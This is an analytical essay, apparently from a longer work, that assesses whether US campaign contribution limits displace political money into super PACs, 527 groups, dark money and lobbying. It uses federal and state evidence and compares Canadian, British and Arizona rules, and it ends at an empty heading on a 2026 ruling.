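Issacharoff and Karlan wrote near the height of the soft money era, when reformers in Congress wanted to ban soft money. They warned that a ban would make matters worse, and the best-known image of the displacement objection comes from their article: "political money, like water, has to go somewhere".

The argument is that people spend money on politics because they care about the outcome and believe that spending improves their chances, and a limit on contributions changes neither. Candidates want all the money they can get, since *Buckley* lets them spend it and they gain nothing by spending less and losing. Issacharoff and Karlan compare the candidate to a starving man with unlimited trips to the buffet and a spoon the size of a thimble. Donors with money left over and candidates who need it will therefore look for another way to connect.

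They then trace where the money goes under successive rules. If the law restricts candidates, donors give to parties. If it restricts parties, they give to PACs and independent committees. If it restricts those groups' advertising, the rich can still own newspapers and broadcasters, and a union or business lobby can start a newspaper. To close that last opening, the government would have to control the press, which the First Amendment forbids, so reformers can redirect political money but can never block every route.

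They also argue that single-issue groups gain power when money moves to them from candidates and parties, because the money no longer passes through institutions that would have diluted its influence. A candidate has to take positions on many issues and win votes from people who disagree about most of them, and a party has to hold a coalition together. Both answer to voters. A single-issue group doesn't need to compromise in this way, and it raises money more easily by stirring up anger about its issue. A Wisconsin state commission, which they quote, had already described a "two-tiered campaign process", with tightly regulated candidates and parties on one tier and unaccountable interest groups on the other.

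In the break-even test, the first claim is about the displacement rate, d, and the second is about relative harm, h. Taken literally, the water image means that all the restricted money moves elsewhere, so d is 1. If that money became at all less accountable, h would be above 1 and every contribution limit would backfire.

Issacharoff and Karlan support the first claim with examples and do not estimate d. Their best example is Senator Russell Feingold of Wisconsin, a leading advocate of reform, who voluntarily restricted his own fundraising in 1998. When he fell in the polls, the national Democratic Party and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, paid for a burst of ads supporting him, and he won. But Issacharoff and Karlan also mention Minnesota, which had strict spending limits and publicly funded debates. Independent groups stayed out of its 1998 race for governor, which the former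 wrestler Jesse Ventura won as a third-party candidate. Unlike water, political money can also leave the system altogether, because a donor who cannot give to a senator can keep the money or spend it on something else.

Some scholars of political parties have supported the claim about accountability. La Raja argues that limits on parties shift influence to ideological factions, because party organisations tend to back relatively moderate candidates who can win, while outside factions prefer candidates who share their views. He argues that campaign finance law gives these factions an advantage, but does not call it the main cause of polarisation.

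### The 2002 ban and the 527 groups

The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 banned national parties, federal candidates and federal officeholders from raising soft money. It also stopped corporations and unions from using their treasuries to pay for "electioneering communications", which are broadcast advertisements that name someone running for federal office and air in the last 60 days before a general election or the last 30 before a primary. In return, it raised most limits on hard money. The Supreme Court upheld most of the Act in 2003.

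Spending by 527 groups surged in the next presidential election. These political organisations, named after the section of the tax code that covers them, could accept gifts of any size as long as they did not expressly tell people how to vote. Bonica puts their spending at $37.5 million in the 2002 election cycle (the two calendar years ending with that year's federal election) and $734 million in the 2004 cycle. The Federal Election Commission's *Reports of Spending for Electioneering Communications* shows that the biggest buyers of electioneering advertisements in October 2004 were Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked the Democratic nominee John Kerry's war record, and The Media Fund, which opposed President George W. Bush. Each had spent more than $3 million since the start of the month.

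La Raja, who counts only campaign advertisements by non-party groups, finds that spending rose from $34 million in 2002 to $234 million in 2004, in 2012 dollars. These totals differ greatly from Bonica's because Bonica includes everything the 527s spent. In both counts, spending rose by several hundred million dollars or to a multiple of its earlier level within two years of the ban, roughly as Issacharoff and Karlan had predicted.

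But a great deal of money stayed with the parties. Their independent expenditures in congressional races rose from $3 million in 2002 to $144 million in 2004, because they could no longer use soft money. In the Brookings tables, the national committees raised $1.58 billion of hard and soft money combined for the 2000 elections, and $1.64 billion of hard money alone for 2004. The parties had replaced the banned money with smaller, disclosed gifts. Corporations that had given soft money could not legally make these gifts, and it is unclear from these totals whether any of the other soft money donors did.

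In the midterm elections, by contrast, the national committees' fundraising fell 22%, from $1.44 billion for 2002 to $1.13 billion for 2006. Outside groups did not make up the difference. In Bonica's figures, soft money, 527 groups and politically active nonprofits together came to $691 million in the 2002 cycle. In the 2006 cycle, with soft money gone, the 527s and nonprofits came to $457 million. The same total rose from $681 million to $770 million between the presidential cycles of 2000 and 2004. Comparing only the presidential years would therefore suggest that the ban achieved nothing, while comparing only the midterms would suggest that it removed about a third of the money.

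### *Citizens United*, *SpeechNow* and super PACs

The Supreme Court narrowed the 2002 advertising restrictions in 2007 and went much further in January 2010 with *Citizens United v. FEC*. The case began when a conservative nonprofit wanted to promote a film attacking Hillary Clinton before the 2008 Democratic primaries. According to Common Dreams, the Court could have ruled on that group's activities alone. Instead, it voted five to four to lift the ban on independent expenditures by corporations and unions generally, building on the reasoning in *Buckley*.

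Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not limit contributions to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. The court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt candidates, neither do the contributions that fund it. This ruling created the super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums from individuals, corporations and unions and spend them on telling people how to vote. It may not contribute to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

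Since 1976 any rich individual could have bought $10 million of advertisements on their own, so these rulings gave the rich less new freedom than it might seem. After 2010 they could also give the $10 million to a professional organisation that pooled it with other large gifts, without the legal doubts that 527 groups faced. Rich individuals became the main users of this option. Bonica finds that corporations gave only $75 million to outside spending groups in the 2012 cycle, about 5% of independent spending, not counting anything they gave through groups with secret donors. The 400 largest donors supplied 12.8% of all federal contributions in 2012 and 19.3% in 2016.

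The 2010 rulings don't fit the usual pattern of a new limit followed by a new route for money, because they removed a limit, and Congress had not just tightened the rules on candidates or parties. A proponent of the hydraulic theory could reply that the older limits were still pushing money toward outside groups and that the courts made it easier for money to go there. Even so, the growth that followed reflects the deregulation of outside groups at least as much as the regulation of candidates.

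*Citizens United* also relaxed restrictions on political spending by nonprofits organised under section 501(c) of the tax code, which generally do not have to name their donors publicly. Americans call such spending "dark money". Bonica reports that these groups spent $184 million in the 2010 cycle and $338 million in 2012, but less than $180 million in each of the next two cycles. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, whose reports then name the nonprofit but not its donors.

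### Outside spending by election cycle

Brookings publishes the longest consistent series. The table adds its House and Senate figures together, in millions of 2018 dollars.

| Cycle | Change in the law | Soft money raised by national parties | Parties' independent expenditures | Outside independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | *Buckley* in 1976 | no figure | none | 1.2 |
| 1980 | | no figure | none | 7.2 |
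| 1988 | | no figure | none | 15.3 |
| 1992 | | 156.3 | none | 11.3 |
| 1996 | Court frees parties' independent spending | 463.3 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| 2000 | | 751.2 | 5.6 | 26.4 |
| 2002 | Soft money ban passed, effective after the election | 692.5 | 3.0 | 22.6 |
| 2004 | | banned | 144.5 | 19.5 |
| 2006 | | banned | 276.5 | 44.9 |
| 2008 | | banned | 263.9 | 51.0 |
| 2010 | *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* | banned | 219.2 | 224.7 |
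| 2012 | | banned | 229.1 | 500.1 |
| 2014 | | banned | 242.5 | 562.8 |
| 2016 | | banned | 265.3 | 700.2 |
| 2018 | | banned | 232.0 | 1,049.7 |

The two independent expenditure columns leave out presidential races. The soft money column covers all the national parties' fundraising and counts transfers between their committees twice.

In 2008, parties spent five times as much as outside groups on independent expenditures in congressional races. The two were level in 2010, and by 2018 outside groups were spending four and a half times as much as the parties. The parties' spending barely changed over that decade, so outside groups' spending added to it rather than replacing it.

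The last column also omits the 527 surge. Its figures fall between 2002 and 2004 because spending counts as an independent expenditure only if it expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat, and the 527s avoided doing so. Some of the growth after 2010 may therefore be a change in what was counted, as groups that had run "issue" advertisements began to tell viewers how to vote.

For 2023–24, the latest complete cycle, the Federal Election Commission's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) reports $4.4 billion of independent expenditures. Super PACs spent $2.7 billion of this, and hybrid PACs, which keep one account for unlimited gifts and another for capped contributions to candidates, spent $1.4 billion. Parties spent $177.5 million. Without the parties, the total is about $4.2 billion, compared with $5.5 billion spent by all presidential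 and congressional candidates. These figures include the presidential race and are not adjusted for inflation, so they are not comparable with those in the table.

The official total still leaves out many advertisements by groups with secret donors. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* finds that groups that disclosed no donors spent more than $276 million on television advertisements in federal races that cycle, excluding local cable, streaming, digital platforms and radio. The Federal Election Commission recorded only $86 million of independent expenditures from everyone other than political committees. Much of the difference is probably advertisements that praised or attacked a candidate without asking for a vote.

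### Other reasons for the growth

Demand for political money was rising for reasons unrelated to contribution limits. La Raja points out that Democrats had held the House by at least 50 seats for decades before 1994, and that either party has had a realistic chance of winning it at every election since. The parties' policies also moved further apart. A close race could now decide who controlled Congress and what laws it passed, so winning one mattered far more to both sides. Average spending by House challengers was flat from 1974 until the early 1990s, then climbed steeply.

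Bonica adds that income and wealth became more concentrated, which gave the largest donors more to spend. Either change could have increased outside spending even if Congress had never limited contributions. A timeline cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effects of the limits, just as raw crime counts in Philadelphia could not separate displacement from a citywide rise. Separating them requires comparing similar elections held under different limits.

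## Did the limits cause the money to move?

State elections allow such a comparison because each state writes its own campaign finance law. At the start of 2010, roughly half the states banned corporations, and often unions, from making independent expenditures in state races. *Citizens United* made those bans unenforceable. Researchers can use the states that never had a ban to estimate how much outside spending would have grown anyway. These states serve the same purpose as the control hot spots in the Philadelphia crime research. In this method, which economists call difference-in-differences, researchers subtract the growth in the unaffected states from the growth in the affected ones and treat the remainder as the effect of ending the bans.

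The design tests the hydraulic argument in reverse, by examining what happens when a ban is lifted. If political money finds its way around limits, as that argument holds, the banned money was already reaching elections by another route. Lifting the ban would then change the route but have little effect on the amount of money or what it bought.

### States that lost a ban

*Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014) compared independent spending in the 2006 and 2010 elections in 16 states, 11 of which had banned corporate independent expenditures. Spending rose from $40 million to $72 million (80%) in the states that lost a ban, and from $38 million to $51 million (34%) in the other five. At the slower rate, spending in the first group would have risen by about $13 million. The remaining $19 million is an estimate of the effect of losing the ban, but it also includes the effects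 of any other differences between the two groups.

The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 32 data points, from 16 states in two elections. In Spencer and Wood's regression, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a fall of about three-quarters to a 76-fold rise, so the bans could have held back a lot of money or none.

*The Impact of Citizens United in the States*, a conference draft by Hamm, Malbin and colleagues (2013), used the same database and the same two elections but reached a different conclusion. It found growth of 65% in ten states that lost a ban and 36% in six others. It called the increases "more or less comparable" and concluded that the ruling had no noticeable direct effect in 2010.

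Spencer and Wood left out North Carolina, where the repeal took effect only in 2011, and Florida, where the available reports covered only ballot measures. Hamm and colleagues included both states, left out Massachusetts, which Spencer and Wood had included, and counted some advertisements that named a candidate without asking for a vote. But most of the disagreement is about interpretation. Spencer and Wood saw an effect in a gap of 46 percentage points, while Hamm and colleagues found a gap of 29 points and did not consider it an effect. If we apply Spencer and Wood's arithmetic to the figures from Hamm and colleagues, the states that lost a ban still gained about $11 million more than the trend elsewhere would predict.

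A later study, *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021), found a wider gap, with independent expenditures growing by 127% in states that lost a ban and by 48% in the rest.

| Study | Growth where a ban ended | Growth elsewhere | Share of the first that the second would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and Wood | 80% | 34% | about 40% |
| Hamm and colleagues | 65% | 36% | about 55% |
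| Gilens and colleagues | 127% | 48% | about 40% |

These are raw growth rates, so a few expensive races in large states could move any of them.

At first, corporations spent very little of the new money under their own names. In Spencer and Wood's 16 states, they reported spending about $5,800 out of $140 million. In the states that lost a ban, nonprofits and 527 groups spent $25 million more than before. Spencer and Wood infer that corporations and unions were paying these groups to avoid publicity. They could not check, because the nonprofits didn't have to name their donors and the 527 groups' records were hard to obtain. Corporations became more visible later. Gilens and colleagues find that in the affected states, corporations' share of all corporate and union independent expenditures rose from 44% in 2006 and 2008 to 68% from 2012 to 2016.

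The increase was also concentrated among medium-sized spenders, who spent between about $1,000 and $40,000 in a state. Spending at the top of the range hardly changed. Spencer and Wood suspect that the largest and most sophisticated spenders had already found ways around the bans, so the ruling may have changed how they spent but not how much. If so, the displacement rate was high for the biggest spenders and much lower for everyone else.

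### Where was the money before the bans ended?

Faster growth after a ban ends doesn't prove that the ban had kept money out of politics. The same donors might have been giving directly to candidates instead. Spencer and Wood looked at 19 states that had introduced bans and found no sign that contributions to candidates for governor rose afterwards. But this check covers only contributions to candidates, which many of the spenders concerned could not legally make, since 23 states also prohibited them from corporations and unions. It could not detect money that went into lobbying or unreported advertisements.

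Gilens and colleagues avoided having to trace the money by studying its possible effect on state policy. For each state that lost a ban, they constructed a mix of unaffected states, weighted to match that state's policy record up to 2009. They then measured how far the state's policy diverged from the mix through 2016.

Corporate income tax rates averaged about 4% lower than the comparison predicted (a 10% tax would become 9.6%). Rates were about 8% lower in states that had banned corporate but not union spending. Rules on lawsuits also moved in favour of corporate defendants. Laws on abortion, gun control and the seizure of private property did not change significantly, which makes a general swing to the right a less likely explanation.

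This is the best evidence against the strong hydraulic claim. If corporations had already found an equally good way to influence state governments, ending the bans should have made little difference to their taxes. The estimate depends on how closely the mix of other states matches what would have happened had the bans stayed, and Republicans also did very well in state legislative elections in 2010. Gilens and colleagues adjust for party control, but three earlier studies they cite found that *Citizens United* helped Republicans win seats, so part of the policy effect may have come through elections.

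### Limits on political parties

The hydraulic argument is mainly about limits on contributions rather than bans on spending. *The Hydraulics of Campaign Money*, a chapter of La Raja and Schaffner's 2015 book on polarisation, tested the argument as it applies to limits on parties by comparing outside spending, in cents per dollar of political contributions, across 20 states.

In the 17 states that limited money going into or out of parties, issue groups spent more than 6 cents, unions and business groups spent about 2 cents each, and parties made independent expenditures of about 7.5 cents. In the three states with no party limits, independent spending was very small. La Raja and Schaffner conclude that tight restrictions on parties cause dramatic increases in independent spending. They also report that where a state limited gifts to candidates but not to parties, the number and total value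 of donations to parties were on average 57% higher.

The second result suggests that donors respond to limits. The first is weak evidence that limits on parties create outside spending, because it compares simple averages without adjusting for other differences between the states. The comparison group has only three states, and the groupings are inconsistent. Ohio appears in two categories, and the number of states without limits is four in one comparison and three in the next. The parties themselves also accounted for over 40% of the independent spending in the states with limits.

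Individual states don't fit the theory neatly either. California and Ohio limited gifts to parties but had little outside spending relative to contributions. Arizona, Maine and Minnesota had a lot, and all three offered candidates public money in return for a cap on their spending. La Raja and Schaffner acknowledge that such caps, and close contests for control of a legislature, also encourage outside spending.

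Hamm and colleagues tried to separate these influences in the 2010 elections for governor, using a regression that includes how much the candidates raised, how close the result was, and who controlled the redrawing of electoral districts. In states that limited contributions to parties, the parties spent 46 cents less per vote on independent expenditures, and groups affiliated or allied with them spent $1.15 more. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a displacement rate of about 250%. But the regression covers only 15 races, and neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The effect on the combined total could easily be zero. In legislative races, party limits had no significant effect on either kind of spending.

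The Republican Governors Association, a national organisation of the party's state governors, shows more clearly how money changes route. In 2010 it spent $12.8 million on independent expenditures in the four states in the sample that limited gifts to parties, and nothing on them in the other 12. In Michigan, which had no such limit, it instead supplied 57% of the state Republican Party's funds. The association, rather than its donors, adjusted to each state's law by choosing the best legal route for the money. The law was only part of the reason for this pattern, because about half of the $12.8 million went to one very close race in Ohio. The equivalent Democratic organisation worked through other political groups almost everywhere, whatever the local rules.

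Issacharoff and Karlan feared that limits on parties would shift power to single-issue groups. Hamm and colleagues found that the money moved instead to organisations of elected officials and party professionals, which they describe as parties in all but the most formal sense. Money that moves to these organisations should lose less accountability than money that moves to single-issue groups, so its relative harm should be lower.

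*Assessing Group Incentives, Independent Spending, and Campaign Finance Law* (Hunt, Kettler and colleagues, 2020), a longer study by many of the same researchers, found even less support for the theory. It examined races for governor and state legislatures from 2006 to 2018. Contribution limits had inconsistent and generally not significant links to independent expenditures, and weak or no links to spending by ideological and issue groups. Partisan competition was a significant driver in most cases. Removing all limits on contributions to candidates and parties would not reverse the spending by ideological and issue groups, according to a Campaign Finance Institute release on Election Law Blog.

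Hunt and colleagues' study deserves more weight than the earlier comparisons because it covers more elections and accounts for competition. The earlier studies also differ on which states count as limited. La Raja and Schaffner class California as a state that restricts gifts to parties, but Hamm and colleagues do not. With so few states, reclassifying one as large as California can change the result. States also did not adopt their limits at random. A state with fierce elections may both pass stricter limits and attract more outside money, which would make it look as if the limits caused the money to move.

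### Companies at the contribution cap

Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, studied individual firms. A company's PAC could give a federal candidate at most $10,000 per election cycle, half for the primary and half for the general election. Lobbying spending had no cap. If the limit displaces money, firms that reach it should spend more on lobbying.

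The main analysis covers lobbying between 2000 and 2008 by 787 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. It compares each firm's lobbying in election cycles when its PAC gave at least one candidate the maximum with its lobbying in cycles when it did not, after removing the trend in the firm's industry. Firms spent about $549,000 more on lobbying in cycles when they reached the cap, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $110,000 to $990,000. That estimate is about half of the $1.1 million that the average firm spent on lobbying per cycle.

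A higher figure of $1.6 million comes from a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at a cut-off. Suppose a university gives scholarships to applicants who score at least 80 on a test. Applicants who score 79 and 80 are nearly identical, so if those who scored 80 later earn much more, the scholarship is the likely cause. In this study, the amount a firm's PAC gave takes the place of the test score, and the cut-off is the $10,000 cap. Fremeth and colleagues found that lobbying was sharply higher among firms that gave exactly the cap than among firms that gave just under it.

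The design works for scholarships because applicants can't choose their exact score, but a firm decides exactly what its PAC gives. Fremeth and colleagues concede that the method therefore requires firms to make occasional mistakes that scatter them around the cap at random. They call this a strong assumption and prefer the $549,000 estimate.

Firms at the cap also differ from firms just below it. A firm at $9,900 wanted to give about that much, but the group at $10,000 includes both firms that wanted to give $10,000 and firms that would have given $200,000 if the law had allowed it. The latter care far more about politics and would probably lobby heavily under any rules. Lobbying would therefore jump at the cap even if the cap had not shifted any money into lobbying. The estimated jump also falls from $3.0 million to $1.6 million as the researchers add controls, which suggests that differences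 between firms produce much of it. The discontinuity result is therefore not a valid measure of what the cap caused.

The $549,000 estimate is better because it compares each firm with itself, but it still cannot account for changes in a firm's interest in politics. If Congress starts to debate a bill that would ruin a firm's main product, the firm may give its allies the maximum and hire more lobbyists in the same year.

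Fremeth and colleagues found no significant link between reaching the cap and spending on research, advertising, dividends or acquisitions, so the link to lobbying does not simply reflect firms spending more on everything. Reaching the cap also predicted lobbying better than heavy PAC spending overall did. But a threatening bill would affect lobbying without affecting dividends, so these checks could miss its effect. And because the cap stayed the same throughout the period, the researchers could not compare one limit with another. They therefore describe their results as partial correlations.

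The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. In the 2008 cycle, the average PAC in the sample gave its candidates about $544,000 in total. If the extra lobbying were displaced contributions, dollar for dollar, a typical PAC must have wanted to double its giving. Yet only 14% of PAC gifts were at the maximum, so most could have been larger. The cap also does not free up cash for lobbyists, because PAC money comes from employees, managers and shareholders, while the company pays for lobbying from its own treasury. A firm may still treat the two as different ways of buying influence.

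Chief executives also added to their PACs' gifts. They gave about $60 more to a candidate who had received almost the maximum from the PAC than to one who had received nothing from it, and about $124 more to one who had received the maximum. This comparison has a similar flaw, because the candidates at the cap are probably the ones the firm values most, but the amounts are trivial even if the limit caused the whole difference.

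### Who replaced the soft money?

The 2002 ban on soft money is a better test for corporations because they paid for both soft money and lobbying from the company treasury. Fremeth and colleagues find that the extra lobbying by firms at the cap rose from about $370,000 per cycle before the ban to about $910,000 after it. This increase is consistent with displacement, but they have lobbying data for only one cycle before the ban and warn against reading too much into the change.

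Corporations did not move their soft money to 527 groups on any large scale. The Brookings volume *Financing the 2004 Election* finds that most large corporate donors of soft money were not heavily involved in funding those groups. Rosendahl (2004), in *Like Water for Conflict*, reports that corporate donors cut their political giving to as little as 10% of their earlier unregulated donations.

Unions and a few very rich people supplied much of the money instead. Unions gave $94 million to Section 527 groups that favoured Democrats. The film producer Steven Bing gave $13.9 million, and the bankers Herb and Marion Sandler gave $13 million. On the Republican side, the Texas home builder Bob Perry gave $8.1 million. The parties also found new donors within the rules. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that supported the ban, counts an additional 3 million individual contributors.

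Steve Weissman and Ruth Hassan of the Campaign Finance Institute put soft money before the ban at $591 million. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Study Looks at Independent 527s in 2004 Election*, they concluded that 527 groups did not replace what the parties had lost. Other counts give very different answers. La Raja's figure for campaign advertising by non-party groups rose by $200 million between 2002 and 2004, about a third of the lost money. Bonica's figure for all spending by 527 groups rose by almost $700 million, nearly 120% of the lost money. Both increases include growth that a presidential election would have brought anyway, so neither measures displacement alone.

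### How much of the growth did the limits cause?

The evidence for substitution is strongest for national party organisations, unions and very rich donors. Party organisations could switch routes almost completely because their staff knew the law in every state and could move money at little cost. Corporations mostly avoided the visible alternatives after 2002. Some of their money may have gone into lobbying, though the figure of $549,000 per firm per cycle is better read as an upper estimate. An unknown amount went to groups that hide their donors. Ideological groups have grown a lot, but Hunt and colleagues give little reason to attribute this growth to contribution limits.

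Growth that also occurred in other states would explain between two-fifths and just over half of the increase in independent spending in the states that lost a ban in 2010. On these figures, the end of the bans could account for at most the rest. Court rulings may also have caused some of the growth in the other states, because *SpeechNow* let outside groups raise unlimited sums even where corporate spending had never been banned.

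Federal elections have no comparison group, so nobody can divide their growth in the same way. *Independent Spending in State Elections After Citizens United* (Malbin, Kettler and colleagues, 2018) reports that independent expenditures in state elections grew by 139% between 2006 and 2014. In congressional races, they reached $647 million in 2016, more than 14 times the 2008 level. Congress did not tighten the contribution limits in those years, so the limits cannot explain why spending rose when it did. The limits may have made outside groups more attractive once the courts removed the legal obstacles. But close contests for control of Congress, wider differences between the parties and larger private fortunes also gave donors reasons to spend more. The state studies link outside spending much more consistently to competition than to contribution limits.

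## Which campaign finance rules limited displacement?

Contribution limits explain only part of the growth in outside spending, and Congress could do little about that part because *Buckley* protects independent expenditures. Elsewhere, lawmakers have extended caps to outside groups, traced the money that passes through them, given donors less reason to move their money away from candidates and parties, or paid candidates to accept limits. The evidence on how well these rules worked is patchy, and for some of them it consists mainly of how people got around them.

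### Capping the outside groups too

Canada and the United Kingdom limit election spending by outside groups (legally "third parties") as well as by candidates and parties. In *Harper v. Canada* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld federal caps on outside groups, then $150,000 nationwide and $3,000 per electoral district. The majority accepted that Parliament may stop the wealthy from dominating elections and drowning out others. The US Supreme Court had rejected that justification in *Buckley*, so Congress cannot copy the Canadian rule.

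Norton Rose Fulbright's *2025 federal election third party regulated activities* gives the caps for Canada's April 2025 election. The table compares them with Britain's 2024 caps and those in an Ontario law that the courts later struck down.

| Law | Cap for one third party | Cap per district | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2025 election | $602,700 | $5,166 | The campaign |
| Ontario, 2021 law | $600,000 | $24,000 | 12 months before the campaign |
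| United Kingdom, 2024 election | about £762,000 | £17,553 | 12 months before polling day |

Canada adjusts its third-party spending caps for inflation. State and Federal Communications' *Expense Limits Updated for Third Party Political Activities in Canadian Federal Elections* (2025) gives the national cap as $617,400 for elections called between April 2025 and March 2026. The British figure is the sum of separate caps for the four nations. England's cap is 2% of what a party contesting every English seat may spend.

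Canada also makes third parties register early, once they have spent $500, according to TEPJF's *CANADA*, a copy of the Canadian statute kept by Mexico's federal electoral court. The British threshold is £10,000. The Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2026) requires registered groups to report their expenses within four months of polling day.

These caps are tiny by American standards. It would take more than 4,000 groups, each spending Canada's maximum, to match the $2.7 billion that US super PACs spent in 2023–24. A rich donor or a large union in Canada can still spend outside the parties, but can't buy much election advertising that way.

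Ontario's caps sharply limited how much a third party could spend on election advertising. The Canadian Press' *Top court finds Ontario spending limits on third-party election ads unconstitutional* (2025) reports that third parties spent $8.64 million on the province's 2014 election, when there was no cap. This was 17% of all election spending. The Working Families Coalition, which unions funded to campaign against the Conservatives, spent $2.5 million of it. From 2017, Ontario allowed a third party to spend $100,000 during the campaign and $600,000 in the six months before it, together less than a third of what the coalition had spent. The caps covered only advertising, so a union could still spend the rest on lobbying or on persuading its own members, and advertising totals would not include that spending.

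### How groups got around the caps

The simplest way to evade a spending cap is to split one group into several, each with its own cap. Canadian law forbids this. British law counts the whole cost of a joint campaign against the cap of every group that takes part.

The best-known British case comes from the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving, had a spending limit of £7 million. As it neared that limit, it paid more than £600,000 for digital advertising for BeLeave, a small youth campaign with a separate limit. The Electoral Commission, which regulates British campaign spending, ruled in 2018 that the two had worked together and that Vote Leave had therefore overspent by almost £500,000. It fined Vote Leave £61,000. The rule against joint campaigns covered this case, but the ruling came two years after the vote and the fine was about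 an eighth of the excess.

Groups can also spend before the regulated period begins. In 2018, Canada responded by adding a second cap, which applies from 30 June in the year of a scheduled election and is set at $700,000 before adjustment for inflation in the TEPJF copy. The Government of Canada's text of the Act also requires a group that registers in this period to file a return within five days if it has spent $10,000 or more since the previous election. This makes earlier spending public but does not limit it. But the second cap depends on the election being held on schedule. The 2025 election was due in October but was held in April, so the capped pre-election period never began.

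Ontario tried to solve the timing problem by doubling its pre-campaign period from six months to twelve. Li's *Limits on third-party spending for political advertising violate the right to vote* recounts that the province first capped third-party spending in 2017 and lengthened the period in 2021. Political parties faced a $1 million cap only in the last six months before the campaign, so during the first six the governing party could advertise as much as it liked while its union critics could not.

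In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Ontario's cap on third-party spending in the year before a campaign, by five votes to four according to York University's *The Right to Know* (2025). The court's summary of *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Working Families Coalition (Canada) Inc* (2025) explains that voters need information from outside the parties, and that the law let parties "drown out the voices of third parties" for an entire year. In *Harper*, the fear that wealthy groups would drown out other voices had justified a cap. Ontario's cap had the opposite effect because it restricted third parties more tightly than political parties. The ruling left room for shorter and more even-handed caps, but it also showed that a government can use the fear of displacement to restrict its critics.

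Canada has tried to close two other routes. According to the Government of Canada's text, a party and a third party may not collude to get around the party's spending limit. Corporations and unions could also pay for a third party's campaign, even though only individuals may give to Canadian parties and candidates. MyParliament summarises a federal bill that would restrict third parties to donations from citizens and permanent residents. Since June 2026, the Government of Canada's text has defined a "Canadian individual" in these terms for third parties' regulated expenses, which suggests that Parliament has enacted the restriction.

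### Tracing money to its source

Disclosure rules can remove one reason to move money, which is to hide who gave it, but they don't stop donors from moving it. Most states still let a donor stay anonymous by passing money to a super PAC through a nonprofit.

In 2022, Arizona voters approved a law against hiding political donors behind intermediaries, with about 72% in favour. Groups that spend more than $50,000 on advertising in a statewide campaign, or more than $25,000 in a smaller one, must publish the original source of every contribution above $5,000, meaning the person or business that earned the money. If the money passed through intermediaries, each must disclose where it got the money. Before using a donation for campaign advertising, the group must tell the donor and allow 21 days to opt out.

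Arizona's law closes a gap that ordinary disclosure leaves open, because donors can no longer hide behind an extra nonprofit in the chain. It also avoids naming donors who gave to a charity for some other purpose and do not want their money used in elections. But 2024 was its first general election, and opponents have challenged the law in court. Even a fall in reported spending would be hard to interpret, because donors who value secrecy could support lobbying or move their money to states with weaker rules. The law should reduce the harm that anonymity does in Arizona's own elections, but one election is not enough to show whether it reduces spending.

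### Treating coordinated spending as a contribution

US law extends contribution limits to some spending outside the campaign. If a person or an outside group spends money in coordination with a candidate, the law counts the spending as a contribution to that candidate. In the US Supreme Court's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan explains in dissent that the rule is necessary because a limit of $7,000 for the primary and general elections together would be pointless if a donor could also pay the candidate's bills. Under a related rule on earmarking, money that a donor gives to a party or committee with an instruction to use it for a particular candidate also counts as a contribution to that candidate.

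Campaigns have learned to work around the coordination rule without breaking it. Johnson and Pardue, in *How to Win Elections and Influence Politicians*, describe how campaign staff speak to friendly super PACs through the press, post material online for them to use, and even raise money alongside them. A candidate can look up a super PAC's donors in its public reports and send them thank-you notes. (Johnson and Pardue both had a stake in the law they criticise. Pardue is deputy general counsel of the National Republican Senatorial Committee, or NRSC, which brought the 2026 case, and Johnson was a lawyer in it.)

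Still, the separation disadvantages outside groups. They can't ask the candidate what to say, and they lose the discounted broadcast rates that candidates receive. *Republican coordinated campaign spending surges after US Supreme Court ruling* (Kruzel, 2026) cites an NRSC memo that puts outside groups' rates at 3 to 13 times those for coordinated advertisements. The NRSC was arguing for its own access to the discount, so its range may be too high. Even at the lowest figure, if a donor moves $3 million from a campaign to a super PAC, it buys only as much airtime as $1 million would have bought the campaign. The displacement rate is then 100% in dollars but only 33% in advertising. The rule has made the money that leaves campaigns less effective, though it hasn't kept money from leaving.

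### "Canals, not dams"

*Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (La Raja and Schaffner, 2015) recommends making accountable routes for political money more attractive instead of trying to hold the money back, an approach it calls building "canals, not dams". It favours routing money through parties because they report their finances in detail and tend to back moderates.

La Raja and Schaffner propose high limits or none on gifts to parties, and modest limits on gifts to candidates. The gap is meant to encourage donors who have reached the candidate limit to give to the party. Parties could support their candidates without restriction, and would also receive public money. La Raja and Schaffner would be content for a party to supply at least half of a candidate's resources.

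An obvious objection is that a donor who may give a candidate only a small sum could give a large one to the party, which could then spend it on that candidate. La Raja and Schaffner agree that this is an important concern. Legislators have usually responded by limiting parties too, and La Raja and Schaffner call the result "whack-a-mole", with a new statute for every new loophole. For example, the 2002 reform put a $10,000 limit on certain gifts to state parties to keep soft money away from federal candidates, but in their view the limit nearly ruined many state parties. They would rather enforce the ban on earmarking and build up parties as professional organisations that decide for themselves where to spend.

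Their argument that looser limits on parties would reduce outside spending rests largely on a weak comparison of states, which found much less independent spending where parties faced no limits. They also make only modest claims about Congress. They write that super PACs and political nonprofits are "firmly institutionalized" at the federal level, and that a very rich donor gains influence from a targeted race even when the favoured candidate loses. They expect outside groups to keep spending heavily even if parties grow stronger.

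### The 2026 ruling on party spending

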